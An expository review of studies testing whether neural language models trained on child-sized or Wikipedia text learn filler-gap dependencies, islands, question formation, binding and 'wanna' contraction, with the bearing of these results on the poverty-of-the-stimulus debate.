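| Construction | With a filler | Without a filler |
|---|---|---|
| Question after "know" | I know who the man liked → full stop | I know that the man liked → him |
| Question after "wonder" | I wonder who the man liked → full stop | I wonder if the man liked → him |
| Main-clause question | Who did the man like → question mark | Did the man like → him |
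| Relative clause | The boy who the man liked → was | The boy and the man liked → him |
| Cleft | It was the boy that the man liked → full stop | It was clear that the man liked → the boy |
| Pseudo-cleft | Who the man liked → was | That the man liked → it |
| Topicalisation | Actually, the boy the man liked → full stop | Actually, the man liked → the boy |

At every word, each layer of a transformer produces a long list of numbers, which we can call its state. Boguraev and colleagues used a method called distributed alignment search to find the part of the state that records the presence of a filler. It works as follows:

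1. Run the model on "I know who the man liked" and record its state at one word in one layer. Call this state s.
2. Run it on "I know that the man liked" and record the state at the matching place. Call this state b.
3. Choose a direction a, which is a list of numbers as long as the state and scaled to length 1. Replace b with b + (s·a − b·a)a, and let the model carry on from there. The dot means multiplying the matching numbers in two lists and adding up the results.
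4. Adjust a over many sentence pairs until the replacement makes the model predict a full stop after "I know that the man liked". The model itself stays unchanged throughout.
5. Use the same direction to insert a filler into a different construction, for example into "It was clear that the man liked", and see whether the model now predicts a full stop there as well.

The formula in the third step replaces b's extent in the direction a with that of s and leaves the rest of b unchanged. Suppose a state had only two numbers, with b = (1, 2), s = (6, 2) and a = (0.6, 0.8). Then s·a = 5.2 and b·a = 2.2, so the new state is b plus 3 times a, which is (2.8, 4.4). Its extent in the direction a is now 5.2, the same as s.

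To measure the effect, they compare the odds of the two next words before and after the replacement:

score = log [ P(him | before) / P(full stop | before) ] + log [ P(full stop | after) / P(him | after) ]

For example, suppose the replacement lowers the probability of "him" from 0.2 to 0.02 and raises that of the full stop from 0.01 to 0.1. The odds go from 20 to 1 in favour of "him" to 5 to 1 in favour of the full stop. This is a shift by a factor of 20 × 5 = 100, which gives a score of 4.6 with natural logarithms. A score of zero means the replacement did not change the odds.

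A direction could pass this test just by making the model predict a full stop in any sentence, with or without a filler. Boguraev and colleagues therefore included a control without fillers, in which the verb determines whether a full stop or "him" should follow, as with "ran" and "liked". Another control used subject-verb agreement, as in "the boy is" and "the boys are", which can also link distant words.

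### What transferred

Boguraev and colleagues trained directions on six constructions and tested them on a seventh. The effect there was significantly larger than the effect on either control, at every word position in sentences with one clause and at nearly every position in sentences with two. This is strong evidence that the model represents fillers in a partly shared way. If it handled each construction separately, a direction learned from questions and relative clauses would be unlikely to create a gap in a cleft.

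The sharing between constructions was uneven. Directions learned from common constructions tended to work well on others, although this trend was weak. Directions learned from other constructions tended to work better on rare constructions than on common ones, and they worked very well on pseudo-clefts. Boguraev and colleagues suggest that a model trains on enough examples of common constructions to develop a robust way of processing them, and then reuses it for similar rare constructions.

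Relative clauses and topicalisation did not fit the trend. Relative clauses were the most common construction but transferred little to the others, and topicalisation was rare but received little transfer from them. Boguraev and colleagues suggest that this is because neither construction resembles the rest. That is reasonable, but they had seven constructions and several kinds of resemblance to choose from, so an explanation found after the fact is weak until somebody tests it on new constructions.

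Two other results are hard to reconcile with a single abstract rule. Transfer was weaker when the filler changed from a person to a thing, as from "who" to "what", even within one construction, though grammarians don't usually think the rule for gaps depends on this difference. A speaker's rule also allows any number of clauses between a filler and its gap, but transfer from sentences with one clause to sentences with two was weak in the middle of the sentence. It was strong for the first few words, where the two kinds of sentence look the same, then fell at the first verb and recovered only towards the second.

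### The same method on less text

The Pythia models learned from web-scale text, so their shared representation is weak evidence of what a child could learn. Desai and Nair (2026), in *Filling in the Mechanisms*, applied the method to a much smaller transformer with the same design as the smallest GPT-2. It learned from the corpus of the BabyLM Challenge, a competition to train models on the amount of language a child might hear. The corpus has about 100 million words and includes speech to children, conversations, television subtitles and simplified Wikipedia articles.

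They tested 19 copies of the model, saved after it had read between 1 million and 100 million tokens. To compare a common construction with a rare one, they used questions like "What did the student read ___?" and topicalisation. These are the average scores after 100 million tokens:

| Direction learned from | Tested on questions | Tested on topicalisation |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 10.56 | 6.21 |
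| Topicalisation | 7.82 | 9.79 |

A direction learned from one construction therefore kept most of its effect on the other, but it always worked better on the construction it came from. Desai and Nair expected transfer to be stronger from questions to topicalisation than the other way round, because questions are much more common, but they found the reverse. One explanation they offer is that the model represents questions in a more specialised way because it sees so many of them. They report in the text that the difference in transfer disappears after 100 million tokens of training, but in a figure caption that it persists.

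The shared representation took time to develop. Scores for questions started at about 0.8 after 1 million tokens. Across the conditions, scores were around 3 after 10 million tokens, and stronger effects, with scores above 8, began to appear after about 50 million. Desai and Nair contrast this with children, who show some sensitivity to fillers and gaps by 18 months and have robust knowledge between ages three and five. They conclude that the model needs far more language than a child and that children need language-specific biases as well as general statistical learning.

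The comparison with 18-month-olds is difficult because nobody knows what score would correspond to an infant's sensitivity. Desai and Nair call scores above 8 strong based on earlier results with Pythia models, not measurements of children. The gap between the model and children also depends on how much speech we assume children hear. At 11 million words a year, a child hears 50 million words in about four and a half years, which falls within the range for robust knowledge. At the lowest of Hart and Risley's rates, hearing that many words would take 15 years. The model also lacks the non-verbal cues children have.

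Desai and Nair's results may also reflect punctuation, because the expected word after a gap in their materials was always a punctuation mark. They acknowledge that more complex sentences are needed to rule this out. Boguraev and colleagues' control with "ran" and "liked" makes this explanation less likely for the larger models.

### How both results can be right

The retraining experiment seems to show separate patterns and the interventions seem to show a shared one, but these results would not conflict even if they came from the same network. The models also differ in design, since Howitt and colleagues used an LSTM and the others used transformers. Design is a more likely explanation for the different results than the amount of training text, because Desai and Nair found partial sharing with about as much text as the LSTM had.

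Suppose a network processes fillers in two steps. It first turns the opening of the sentence into a filler signal between 0 and 1, then raises its expectation of a gap by 4 bits times that signal. All constructions share the second step, but each has its own first step, because the network has to learn separately that "what", "it is these snacks that" and "these snacks" can introduce a filler. Suppose also that the signal is 0.8 for clefts and 0 for topicalisation.

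Training on more clefts might raise their signal to 1, which would increase the effect from 3.2 bits to 4. The effect for topicalisation would still be 0 × 4 = 0, so a retraining experiment would show no transfer. But if a researcher copied the signal from a cleft into the matching place in "Actually, the man liked", the expectation of a gap would rise by the full 4 bits, which would show that the same network does have a shared mechanism.

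Using surprisal alone can also lead to the opposite mistake, which is to conclude that a network has learned a general rule when it has learned separate patterns. A network with seven separate gap detectors could give the same surprisals as a network with one, if its training text had enough examples of each construction, so we could not use good scores on all seven to distinguish the two networks.

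The studies also test different parts of the grammar. Neither intervention study tested islands. They found a shared expectation that a filler will have a gap, which is compatible with Bhattacharya and van Schijndel's finding that networks detect the dependency without sharing its constraints. The poverty-of-the-stimulus argument depends much more on the constraints than on the dependency itself.

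Retraining also comes closer to testing what matters for that argument, which is whether examples of one construction reduce the number needed for another. Interventions are done on a network that has finished learning, so any shared mechanism they reveal could have formed late, after the network had already seen plenty of examples of each construction. Howitt and colleagues asked the right question but chose constructions that the network either mostly knew or could not learn. A better experiment would use a construction that the network learns from, say, 400 direct examples, and test whether adding questions or clefts reduces that number. Researchers can also remove the direct evidence altogether.

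### Islands in Norwegian

Norwegian offers another way to find out where a network's knowledge comes from. Embedded questions are islands in English but not in Norwegian:

- Norwegian, grammatical: "Det var boka som jeg lurte på om han hadde lest ___."
- English, ungrammatical: "That was the book that I wondered whether he had read ___."

Subjects are islands in both languages.

Chowdhury and Zamparelli suspected that networks only lose track of fillers in complicated structures. If so, networks should fail in Norwegian, where they have to keep track of the filler inside embedded questions. To test this, Kobzeva, Arehalli and colleagues trained LSTMs on Norwegian Wikipedia in *Neural Networks Can Learn Patterns of Island-insensitivity in Norwegian*. They then compared Norwegian and English more closely in *Learning filler-gap dependencies with neural language models* (2025), testing an LSTM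 and a GPT-2 model in each language on sentences that were translations of each other. The Norwegian models were trained on 113 million tokens of Wikipedia and the English models on 90 million.

| Position of the gap | What speakers accept | Norwegian models | English models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside a subject | Neither language allows it | Correct | Correct |
| Inside a "whether" clause | Only Norwegian allows it | Correct | Correct |
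| Inside a question with a word like "where" | Only Norwegian allows it | Linked the filler to the gap, but did not expect a gap in advance | Wrongly linked the filler to a subject gap |
| Below several clauses, without "that" | Both allow it | Mostly correct, weaker with depth | Mostly correct, weaker with depth |
| Below several clauses, with "that" | Both allow it | Much weaker link | Much weaker link |

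The results for "whether" clauses are the most important. The experiments used the same design and matched sentences in both languages, so the difference in results must come from the training text. This is good evidence against the idea that English models pass tests of "whether" islands only because embedded questions overload them.

The other rows show that what the models learned was less consistent than a speaker's rule. The English LSTM, the Wikipedia model that passed Wilcox and colleagues' tests on "whether" clauses, linked fillers to subject gaps in questions with words like "where", as in "Those are the students that I don't know where ___ come from". English speakers reject these gaps as well as gaps in "whether" clauses. Adding "that" should not affect the link between a filler and an object gap. In an experiment by Ritchart and colleagues, people accepted such sentences with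 two layers of embedding just as readily with "that" as without it, but in the models the link weakened with almost every added "that". Kobzeva and colleagues conclude that current evidence does not support the claim that fillers, gaps and islands are learnable without biases specific to language. That is a fair conclusion about the full list of properties, but the success with "whether" clauses still requires no such bias unless the networks already have one.

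### From relative clauses to questions

The Norwegian training text also provides evidence about transfer between constructions. *Learning the (un)attested* (Kobzeva, 2025), a doctoral thesis that brings these studies together, reports a partial search of the Norwegian Wikipedia text. The search found 33 sentences in which a gap inside an embedded question belonged to a filler outside it. These were relative clauses and topicalisations, along the lines of "a situation that the government did not know how they should handle ___", and none were questions. Yet the models treated questions of this kind much like relative clauses, as Norwegian speakers do. They may have learned from relative clauses that embedded questions can contain gaps and applied this to questions.

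This would be the kind of transfer that Howitt and colleagues failed to find, but it isn't certain. The search was not exhaustive and may have missed direct examples in the training text. Kobzeva also points out that "om", the Norwegian word for "whether", can mean "about" or "around". It therefore appears in many contexts in the training text, which might lower the models' surprisal at the test words for reasons unrelated to islands.

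Kobzeva and the linguist Dave Kush adapted Pearl and Sprouse's path-counting program to Norwegian and trained it on children's fiction. The program keeps separate counts for questions and relative clauses, so it cannot transfer what it learns about one to the other. The corpus of about 4 million words contained 31 sentences with a gap inside an embedded question, and again none of them were questions. The program correctly accepted such gaps in relative clauses but wrongly rejected them in questions. It even rejected the Norwegian equivalent of "Who did you say ___ called?", because the corpus had no example of that path in a question.

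Merging the counts would correct the first error but could create others, because people do not treat all constructions alike. According to Anne Abeillé and colleagues, whose work Kobzeva discusses, English speakers reject "Of which car did the color ___ delight the baseball player?" but accept "The dealer sold a car of which the color ___ delighted the baseball player." The gap is inside a subject in both sentences, but the first is a question and the second contains a relative clause. Kobzeva suggests that the learner could count relative clauses as evidence about questions but give them less weight than questions themselves.

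## Whether a child's amount of language is enough

Unlike children, the Norwegian and English models in these comparisons learned from Wikipedia. *What Artificial Neural Networks Can Tell Us About Human Language Acquisition* (Warstadt and Bowman, 2022) explains which differences between a model and a child weaken an experiment and which strengthen it.

They recommend a kind of deprivation experiment, in which researchers train a model without something that might help a learner, such as examples of a construction or an innate preference for hierarchical rules. If the model still learns the rule being tested, and had no other advantage over a child, then children could probably do without that help too. A success is more convincing if the model was at a disadvantage, for example because it read fewer words than a child hears and never saw the things people talk about. But a model that has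 read a hundred lifetimes of text may owe its success to the extra text.

Failures are harder to interpret. To show that children need innate help, researchers would need a model that fails despite having everything else children have, including sight, intonation and people to talk to. They can easily reduce the amount of text a model trains on, but they can't yet give it all these other things. Warstadt and Bowman conclude that such experiments are better suited to supporting empiricist claims than nativist ones. Like Wilcox and colleagues, they add that even a clear success would not show that children lack the innate knowledge.

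A model's built-in biases could also give it an unfair advantage. Warstadt and Bowman define the innate advantage of a learner L as:

A(L, H*) = the sum of P(e) over all environments e in which L(e) belongs to H*

P(e) is the probability of growing up in environment e, L(e) is the generalisation the learner reaches in that environment, and H* is the set of generalisations we would accept from a native speaker. Suppose a learner could grow up in a talkative, average or quiet household, with probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3. If it reached an acceptable grammar in the talkative and average households but not in the quiet one, its advantage would be 0.2 + 0.5 = 0.7.

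On this definition, a network with biases is an unfair test only if it finds the right grammar more readily than an infant would. Nobody can measure this in infants, so Warstadt and Bowman rely on indirect evidence. They cite experiments in which LSTMs and transformers without pretraining failed to adopt hierarchical rules, and they expect an infant to start with a stronger bias towards real grammars. However, the transformers that Kharitonov and Chaabouni trained did choose a hierarchical rule, which is a reason for some caution about this evidence.

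### Child-sized training text

The BabyLM Challenge has given researchers standard corpora for training language models without their usual advantage in the amount of text. In *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge*, Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues (2025) describe the first round, held in 2023, and its two English corpora of about 10 million and 100 million words. They based these sizes on an estimate that children hear 2 to 7 million words a year. That comes to 24 to 84 million words by age 12, which they rounded up to 100 million. The smaller corpus matches the amount a child hears in the first two to five years.

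Children master most of the grammar in this debate by about age five. At the same rates, they have heard 10 to 35 million words by then, so a model that succeeds only with 100 million words has still had too much text for a fair comparison.

The corpora also differ from children's input in the kind of language they contain. A little over half of the text is transcribed or scripted speech, but film subtitles make up 31 percent of the text and speech to children only 5 percent. Fewer than 10 million words of transcribed speech to children were available. According to Bazin and colleagues, researchers have not agreed on what a realistic mixture would be, and the winner of the third round's 10-million-word track used no speech to children at all.

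Bazin and colleagues also object that models read the same text several times, while a child hears each utterance once. The first two rounds set no limit on the number of passes, and the later ones allow ten, so a model given 100 million words can process a billion. Warstadt and colleagues defend repetition by pointing out that people replay some experiences in memory, but nobody has shown that children replay sentences on anything like this scale.

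The competition has made small models much better. The winners of the first round outperformed Llama 2, a Meta model trained on trillions of words, on the competition's tests. These included BLiMP, a set of 67,000 minimal pairs covering many parts of English grammar. Bazin and colleagues report that the best BLiMP scores were 81 percent after 10 million words of training and 86 percent after 100 million, compared with roughly 90 percent for people. Both scores came from a hybrid model that learns to predict the next word and to fill in missing words from the text on either side. The best GPT-2 model, which only predicts the next word, reached 75 percent with 100 million words.

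Warstadt and Bowman suggest making up for the smaller amount of text with pictures or conversation. *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (2024) reports that the organisers released a corpus for models that learn from both images and text. The experiments below use only text.

### Yes/no questions from speech to children

In *How poor is the stimulus?*, Yedetore, Linzen and colleagues (2023) trained an LSTM and a transformer on speech to children, excluding the children's replies. The training text contained nearly as many words as the least talked-to children in Hart and Risley's study heard by age three. Lan and colleagues later tested both models as their two smallest networks.

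The networks learned the general patterns of this text well. Their average perplexity on new sentences was about 20, compared with 24 for a 5-gram model, and they scored above 90 percent on most of a set of simple grammatical tests. Yedetore and colleagues then gave them six ways of turning a statement into a question. For "The dog who has seen a boy did try", in which "did" is the main auxiliary and "has" comes first, the candidates were:

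| Auxiliary at the front | Auxiliary deleted from the statement | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Main | Main | Did the dog who has seen a boy try? (correct) |
| Main | None | Did the dog who has seen a boy did try? |
| Main | First | Did the dog who seen a boy did try? |
| First | Main | Has the dog who has seen a boy try? |
| First | None | Has the dog who has seen a boy did try? |
| First | First | Has the dog who seen a boy did try? |

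Each network's choice was the question with the lowest perplexity per word. Both kinds of network most often chose the type "Has the dog who has seen a boy try?" The correct type was their second-rarest choice. The two types with the main auxiliary at the front and no missing "has" together made up 26 percent of the LSTM's choices and 27 percent of the transformer's, compared with the 33 percent expected from random guessing.

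The question type that the networks favoured differs from the correct one only in its first word. Every short stretch of either question is possible English, so a network can tell them apart only by connecting the opening auxiliary with "try", eight words later. Yedetore and colleagues got similar results with a score that corrects for the frequency of individual words.

In another experiment, they trained networks on 10,870 pairs of statements and questions from the recordings, such as "you can spell your name" and "can you spell your name?" The networks almost always began ordinary new questions with the right word. When the main clause's auxiliary was not the first in the sentence, the networks followed the first-auxiliary rule more often than the correct one. For some pairs of auxiliaries, they followed neither rule and usually began the question with the same auxiliary, whichever clause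 it came from. First training the networks to predict the next word in the whole corpus helped the LSTMs a little and made the transformers worse.

The results refute the idea that any learner will find the right rule if it captures the statistics of speech to children. Yedetore and colleagues say they can't tell whether some other general learner would succeed or whether only a learner with a hierarchical bias could. They lean towards the second, because LSTMs and transformers were the best general learners available. By Warstadt and Bowman's reasoning, this inference is weak because the networks had no access to meaning, intonation or the situation, any of which might help a child work out which words belong together. The networks did have one advantage over children, since their text was already divided into words.

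### Islands at 10 and 100 million words

The Wikipedia LSTM that Wilcox and colleagues tested learned a good deal about islands from 90 million tokens. In *Mind the Gap*, Chang, Huang and colleagues (2025) instead trained GPT-2 models on 10 and 100 million words from the BabyLM corpora. They used the two-by-two design with fillers and gaps, and measured surprisal both at the critical region and averaged over the whole embedded clause.

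The 10-million-word model showed no statistically significant link between fillers and gaps in any construction. The 100-million-word model linked fillers to object gaps, even when a long phrase came between them, but not to gaps after prepositions. With surprisal averaged over the clause, the larger model also met the criteria for "whether" islands. It linked fillers to gaps in sentences with adjunct clauses, but the link did not weaken inside the adjunct island.

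Chang and colleagues also tested two entries from the competition. ConcreteGPT was trained on 10 million words ordered from concrete language to abstract, and BabbleGPT was trained on 100 million words converted into speech sounds. ConcreteGPT did somewhat better than the plain 10-million-word model, while BabbleGPT's results were mixed. Even the original GPT-2, trained on 40 gigabytes of text, did not pass every test.

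Each construction had only 20 sets of sentences, compared with the 63 that Wilcox and colleagues used for their basic test. With so few sets, a real effect can easily fail to reach significance, so the 10-million-word model may have learned more than the tests could detect. The positive results are more informative, although Chang and colleagues ran enough tests that a few could be significant by chance.

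Chang and colleagues also added 100 sentences with adjunct clauses to each corpus and trained the models again. The corpora already contained 4,145 and 20,115 such sentences, so this added about 2.4 and 0.5 percent. Afterwards, the larger model passed one measure of adjunct islands that it had failed before. Chang and colleagues regard the remaining failures as a sign that the models lack innate biases that people have. But the new sentences contained no fillers or gaps, so they did little more than add to the thousands of similar examples already in the corpora. A lack of improvement would therefore have been weak evidence about innate biases, and the small improvement could be variation between training runs. The paper's closing statement that the question remains open fits the evidence better.

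### Four phenomena in one benchmark

The most systematic test at this scale is PoSH-Bench, which Yang and colleagues built to cover four phenomena that nativists often cite. It has nine subcategories with 500 minimal pairs each.

| Phenomenon | Subcategories | Grammatical | Ungrammatical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no questions | Three kinds of relative clause | Will the man who did read the book leave? | Did the man who read the book will leave? |
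| Islands | Complex noun phrase, wh-island, adjunct | Who did he trust after seeing Jack? | Who did he trust Jack after seeing? |
| Binding | Nearness, position in the phrase | The boy said the girl likes herself. | The boy said the girl likes himself. |
| "Wanna" | One | When do you wanna laugh? | Who do you wanna laugh? |

Binding concerns words like "herself", which linguists call reflexives. A reflexive must refer to something in its own clause, and the phrase it refers to can't be inside another phrase. In "The boy said the girl's dad likes himself", "himself" has to refer to the dad. The "wanna" rule prevents English speakers from shortening "want" and "to" to "wanna" when there is a gap between them, as in the grammatical question "Who do you want ___ to laugh?"

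Yang and colleagues trained transformers, LSTMs and 5-gram models on 10, 30, 50 and 100 million words. In the three smaller corpora, about three-quarters of the text is transcribed speech or subtitles, and the rest is simple writing, including stories generated by AI. For comparison, they used Wikipedia text of the same sizes.

To find out whether models need direct evidence, the researchers removed it from the three smaller corpora. They parsed every sentence with a program and deleted questions with a relative clause attached to the subject, which made up 0.22 percent of all sentences. They also deleted any sentence in which at least two nouns or pronouns came before a reflexive, another 0.067 percent. The rules were deliberately broad, so they also removed sentences that weren't direct evidence. The researchers then checked 1,000 of the remaining sentences most likely to contain evidence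 about questions and found none that did. Among 1,000 remaining sentences with reflexives, they found six that contained direct evidence. They also made a second version of each corpus, in which they put direct evidence back at its natural rate while keeping the number of sentences the same.

They removed nothing for islands or "wanna". Both rules forbid something, so no grammatical sentence directly shows that they exist.

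For each pair, Yang and colleagues counted the model as correct if the whole grammatical sentence had lower perplexity than the whole ungrammatical one. The table gives the transformer's score, averaged over three training runs, and then the 5-gram model's. Only the largest of the four corpora contains direct evidence.

| Words | Islands | Questions | Binding | "Wanna" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 68.2 / 58.3 | 55.7 / 60.7 | 52.8 / 45.3 | 77.7 / 77.4 |
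| 30 million | 72.0 / 60.8 | 54.7 / 56.8 | 57.6 / 43.1 | 70.1 / 79.6 |
| 50 million | 72.2 / 61.4 | 53.8 / 56.9 | 65.1 / 43.1 | 84.9 / 74.6 |
| 100 million | 81.5 / 63.9 | 51.9 / 57.5 | 73.1 / 43.4 | 92.1 / 73.6 |

The largest corpus also contains proportionally less speech, so the last row differs from the others in more than size.

### What the 5-gram scores reveal

The transformer's scores at 10 million words are all significantly above chance. Yang and colleagues infer that transformers can extract hierarchical regularities from indirect evidence alone. The 5-gram scores make this hard to accept for two of the four phenomena. The 5-gram model, which uses only the four preceding words, beat the transformer on questions at every size and nearly equalled it on "wanna" at 10 million words.

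The two sentences in a "wanna" pair differ only in their opening question word. In longer pairs, such as "When does the happy girl wanna help the teacher?" and the same sentence with "who", the question word is too far back for the 5-gram model to use when predicting "wanna". Which sentence the model rates as more probable therefore depends entirely on how common "when" and "who" are before words like "does the happy girl". This also explains why the model's scores varied so much. With 50 million words of text, it scored 74.6 percent when direct evidence about questions and reflexives was missing and 5.8 percent when that evidence was included.

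A transformer can take "wanna" into account, but passing these pairs doesn't show that it does. A model that expected "when" or "why" in a question ending in "laugh" would pass, but it would also wrongly reject "Who do you want to laugh?" Yang and colleagues suggest that associations of this kind explain why models trained on Wikipedia, where "wanna" is very rare, scored only 25.6 percent at 10 million words. The same kind of association could produce a high score in models trained on other text.

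A difference-in-differences test would be more informative. It would measure how much replacing "want to" with "wanna" raises surprisal after "who", and subtract the increase after "when". Yang and colleagues avoided "want to" because it is much more common than "wanna", but the subtraction would cancel out the effect of that difference in frequency.

Some of the island pairs have a similar weakness. In one kind of wh-island pair, the grammatical sentence has "that" where the ungrammatical one has "whether", a rarer word. When trained on 50 million words with direct evidence restored, the 5-gram model got every wh-island pair right. With 10 million words, it scored 72.4 percent on adjunct islands, compared with 73.5 percent for the transformer. Even a model with a very short context can assign high surprisal to a sentence that ends in "after seeing?"

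Complex noun phrases are a better test, because word sequences seem to favour the wrong answer. The test pairs the grammatical "What did Ruth who helped the girl like?" with the ungrammatical "What did Ruth who helped like the girl?" The 5-gram model scored 25.6 percent when trained on 10 million words and 36.2 percent when trained on 100 million. The transformer's score rose from 37.4 to 65.4 percent, so it had learned something that short word sequences do not supply. But it did so only with more text than a five-year-old has heard.

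Binding also gives clearer evidence, because Yang and colleagues balanced masculine and feminine reflexives so that a model would not benefit from preferring the more common word. With that control, the 5-gram model stayed below 50 percent. But the transformer improved mostly on pairs like "The boy said the girl likes herself", where it reached 91.1 percent. It reached only 55.1 percent on the pairs about position within a phrase.

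A model could get roughly these scores by matching the reflexive with the nearest noun before it. That rule works for "The man said that John's sister likes herself" but not for "The woman said that the man who saw the girl likes himself", and the position pairs include both kinds of sentence. Nativists cite binding because it depends on structure, so a score of 73.1 percent that might come from a nearest-noun rule is weak evidence against them.

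### Children and large models on the same phenomena

Yang and colleagues collected children's results from earlier studies. The last two columns give the transformer's scores.

| | Younger children | Older children | 10 million words | 100 million words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adjunct islands | 67% at age 3 | 78% at age 4 | 73.5% | 94.3% |
| Complex noun phrases | 55.3% at 3 to 4 | 92.5% at 4 to 5 | 37.4% | 65.4% |
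| Questions | 38% up to 4 years 7 months | 80% up to 5 years 11 months | 55.7% | 51.9% |
| Binding | 57.5% at 4 to 4½ | 89.4% at 6 to 6½ | 52.8% | 73.1% |

Yang and colleagues warn against comparing these percentages directly, because the children produced sentences or acted them out with toys. A model choosing between two sentences can be right half the time by guessing, while a child making up a question can go wrong in many ways. The younger children's 38 percent on questions may therefore reflect more knowledge than the transformer's 55.7 percent.

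The direction of change is easier to compare. Children improve greatly on questions between the ages of three and six, whereas the transformer got slightly worse as its corpus grew tenfold. It did better when trained on Wikipedia, scoring about 60 percent at every corpus size, although Yang and colleagues say in their discussion that child-oriented text was better for questions too. On adjunct islands the transformer seems to match children, but so does the 5-gram model, which scored 82.8 percent at 30 million words.

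GPT-5.4, a much larger commercial model from OpenAI, did well in all nine subcategories, scoring from 91.6 percent on "wanna" to 100 percent on the simpler binding pairs. Yang and colleagues showed it both sentences and asked which was grammatical, rather than measuring its surprisal, so the usual doubts about prompting apply. They scored the original GPT-2 by perplexity, and it reached 95.1 percent on islands and 78.7 percent on questions but only 43.6 percent on "wanna".

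GPT-5.4's scores show that the sentences are clear enough to judge. These scores and LLaMA 3.2's success with parasitic gaps make it harder to attribute the smaller models' failures to the transformer design, but neither result is evidence that a child's amount of text is enough.

### With and without direct evidence

Restoring the direct evidence made little consistent difference. The transformer trained on 10 million words scored 55.0 percent on questions when the evidence was included and 55.7 percent when it was removed. On binding, it scored 53.4 percent with the evidence and 52.8 percent without it. In some cases, models did better without the evidence. Yang and colleagues suggest that removing complicated questions may have made the rest of the text easier to learn from.

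For questions, this result doesn't support the empiricist claim that indirect evidence is enough and that Legate and Yang were counting the wrong sentences, because the model had hardly learned the rule in either condition. The result is more of a problem for the view that a few thousand decisive examples would be enough, since the transformer gained nothing from roughly that many. The 10-million-word corpus has 1.4 million sentences, and 0.22 percent of them is about 3,000. Some of these are false alarms, but the number is well above the 500 or so that a child would hear by the age of three at Nina's rate.

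Other researchers have had more success with the same method. Yang and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which Patil and colleagues filtered constructions out of a corpus and found that models could still generalise to them from indirect evidence. Their tests included binding and islands, but their models learned from text written for adults. Misra and Mahowald (2024) reported that models learn rare constructions from related ones that are less rare, but the phenomenon they tested is not one usually cited in poverty-of-the-stimulus arguments. These studies support the claim that a model can learn a pattern without examples of it, but they don't show that speech to children contains enough indirect evidence to learn the disputed rules.

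### Adding biases to the learner

If a neutral learner fails at this scale, a nativist would expect a learner with the right bias to do better. Yang and colleagues tested this by giving a small transformer three different biases and training it on the 10-million-word corpus without direct evidence.

- **Nested structure.** Before it read any English, the model spent 2,000 training steps on strings of brackets in which every opening bracket has a closing partner later on. To predict these strings, a model has to keep track of several unfinished units at once. This gives it a mild expectation of structure without any information about English.
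- **Syntax trees.** During training, the researchers pushed the model to connect words according to their distance in a syntax tree, not just their position in the sentence. A parsing program supplied the trees.
- **Fading recency.** The model started with a strong preference for recent words, which weakened as training went on. The idea comes from Elissa Newport's proposal that children learn grammar well partly because their working memory is limited.

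The recency bias works by subtracting a penalty from the score that determines how much attention the model pays to an earlier word:

penalty = distance × 0.6^t

Here t counts the passes through the text. For a word ten places back, the penalty is 6 when t = 1. A word that would otherwise get as much attention as the current one then gets only e^−6, or about 1/400, as much. When t = 10, the penalty is 0.06 and the word gets about 94 percent as much.

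Syntax trees helped most on BLiMP and two other broad tests of grammar, followed by the recency bias. On PoSH-Bench the gains were smaller, and no single bias helped with every phenomenon. Trees helped with questions and binding but not with islands, which improved when the researchers combined the brackets with the recency bias.

The result for trees on questions fits the nativist view, since the correct rule refers to the kind of structure the trees describe. But the trees came from a program that could already parse English, so they gave the model information about particular sentences as well as a general bias. Gulrajani and Lidz's objection to Pearl and Sprouse's learner applies here too, because a child who is still learning the grammar doesn't have an adult's parses. The bracket training is a fairer model of an innate bias, and on its own it did not bring the transformer close to children's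 level.

Yang and colleagues tested only one version of each bias, with one size of corpus, and they note that other versions might work better. Their experiment therefore can't rule out an innate bias like the one nativists propose, but it shows that a general bias towards nested structure, at least in this form, is not enough to make a transformer learn from 10 million words the way children do.
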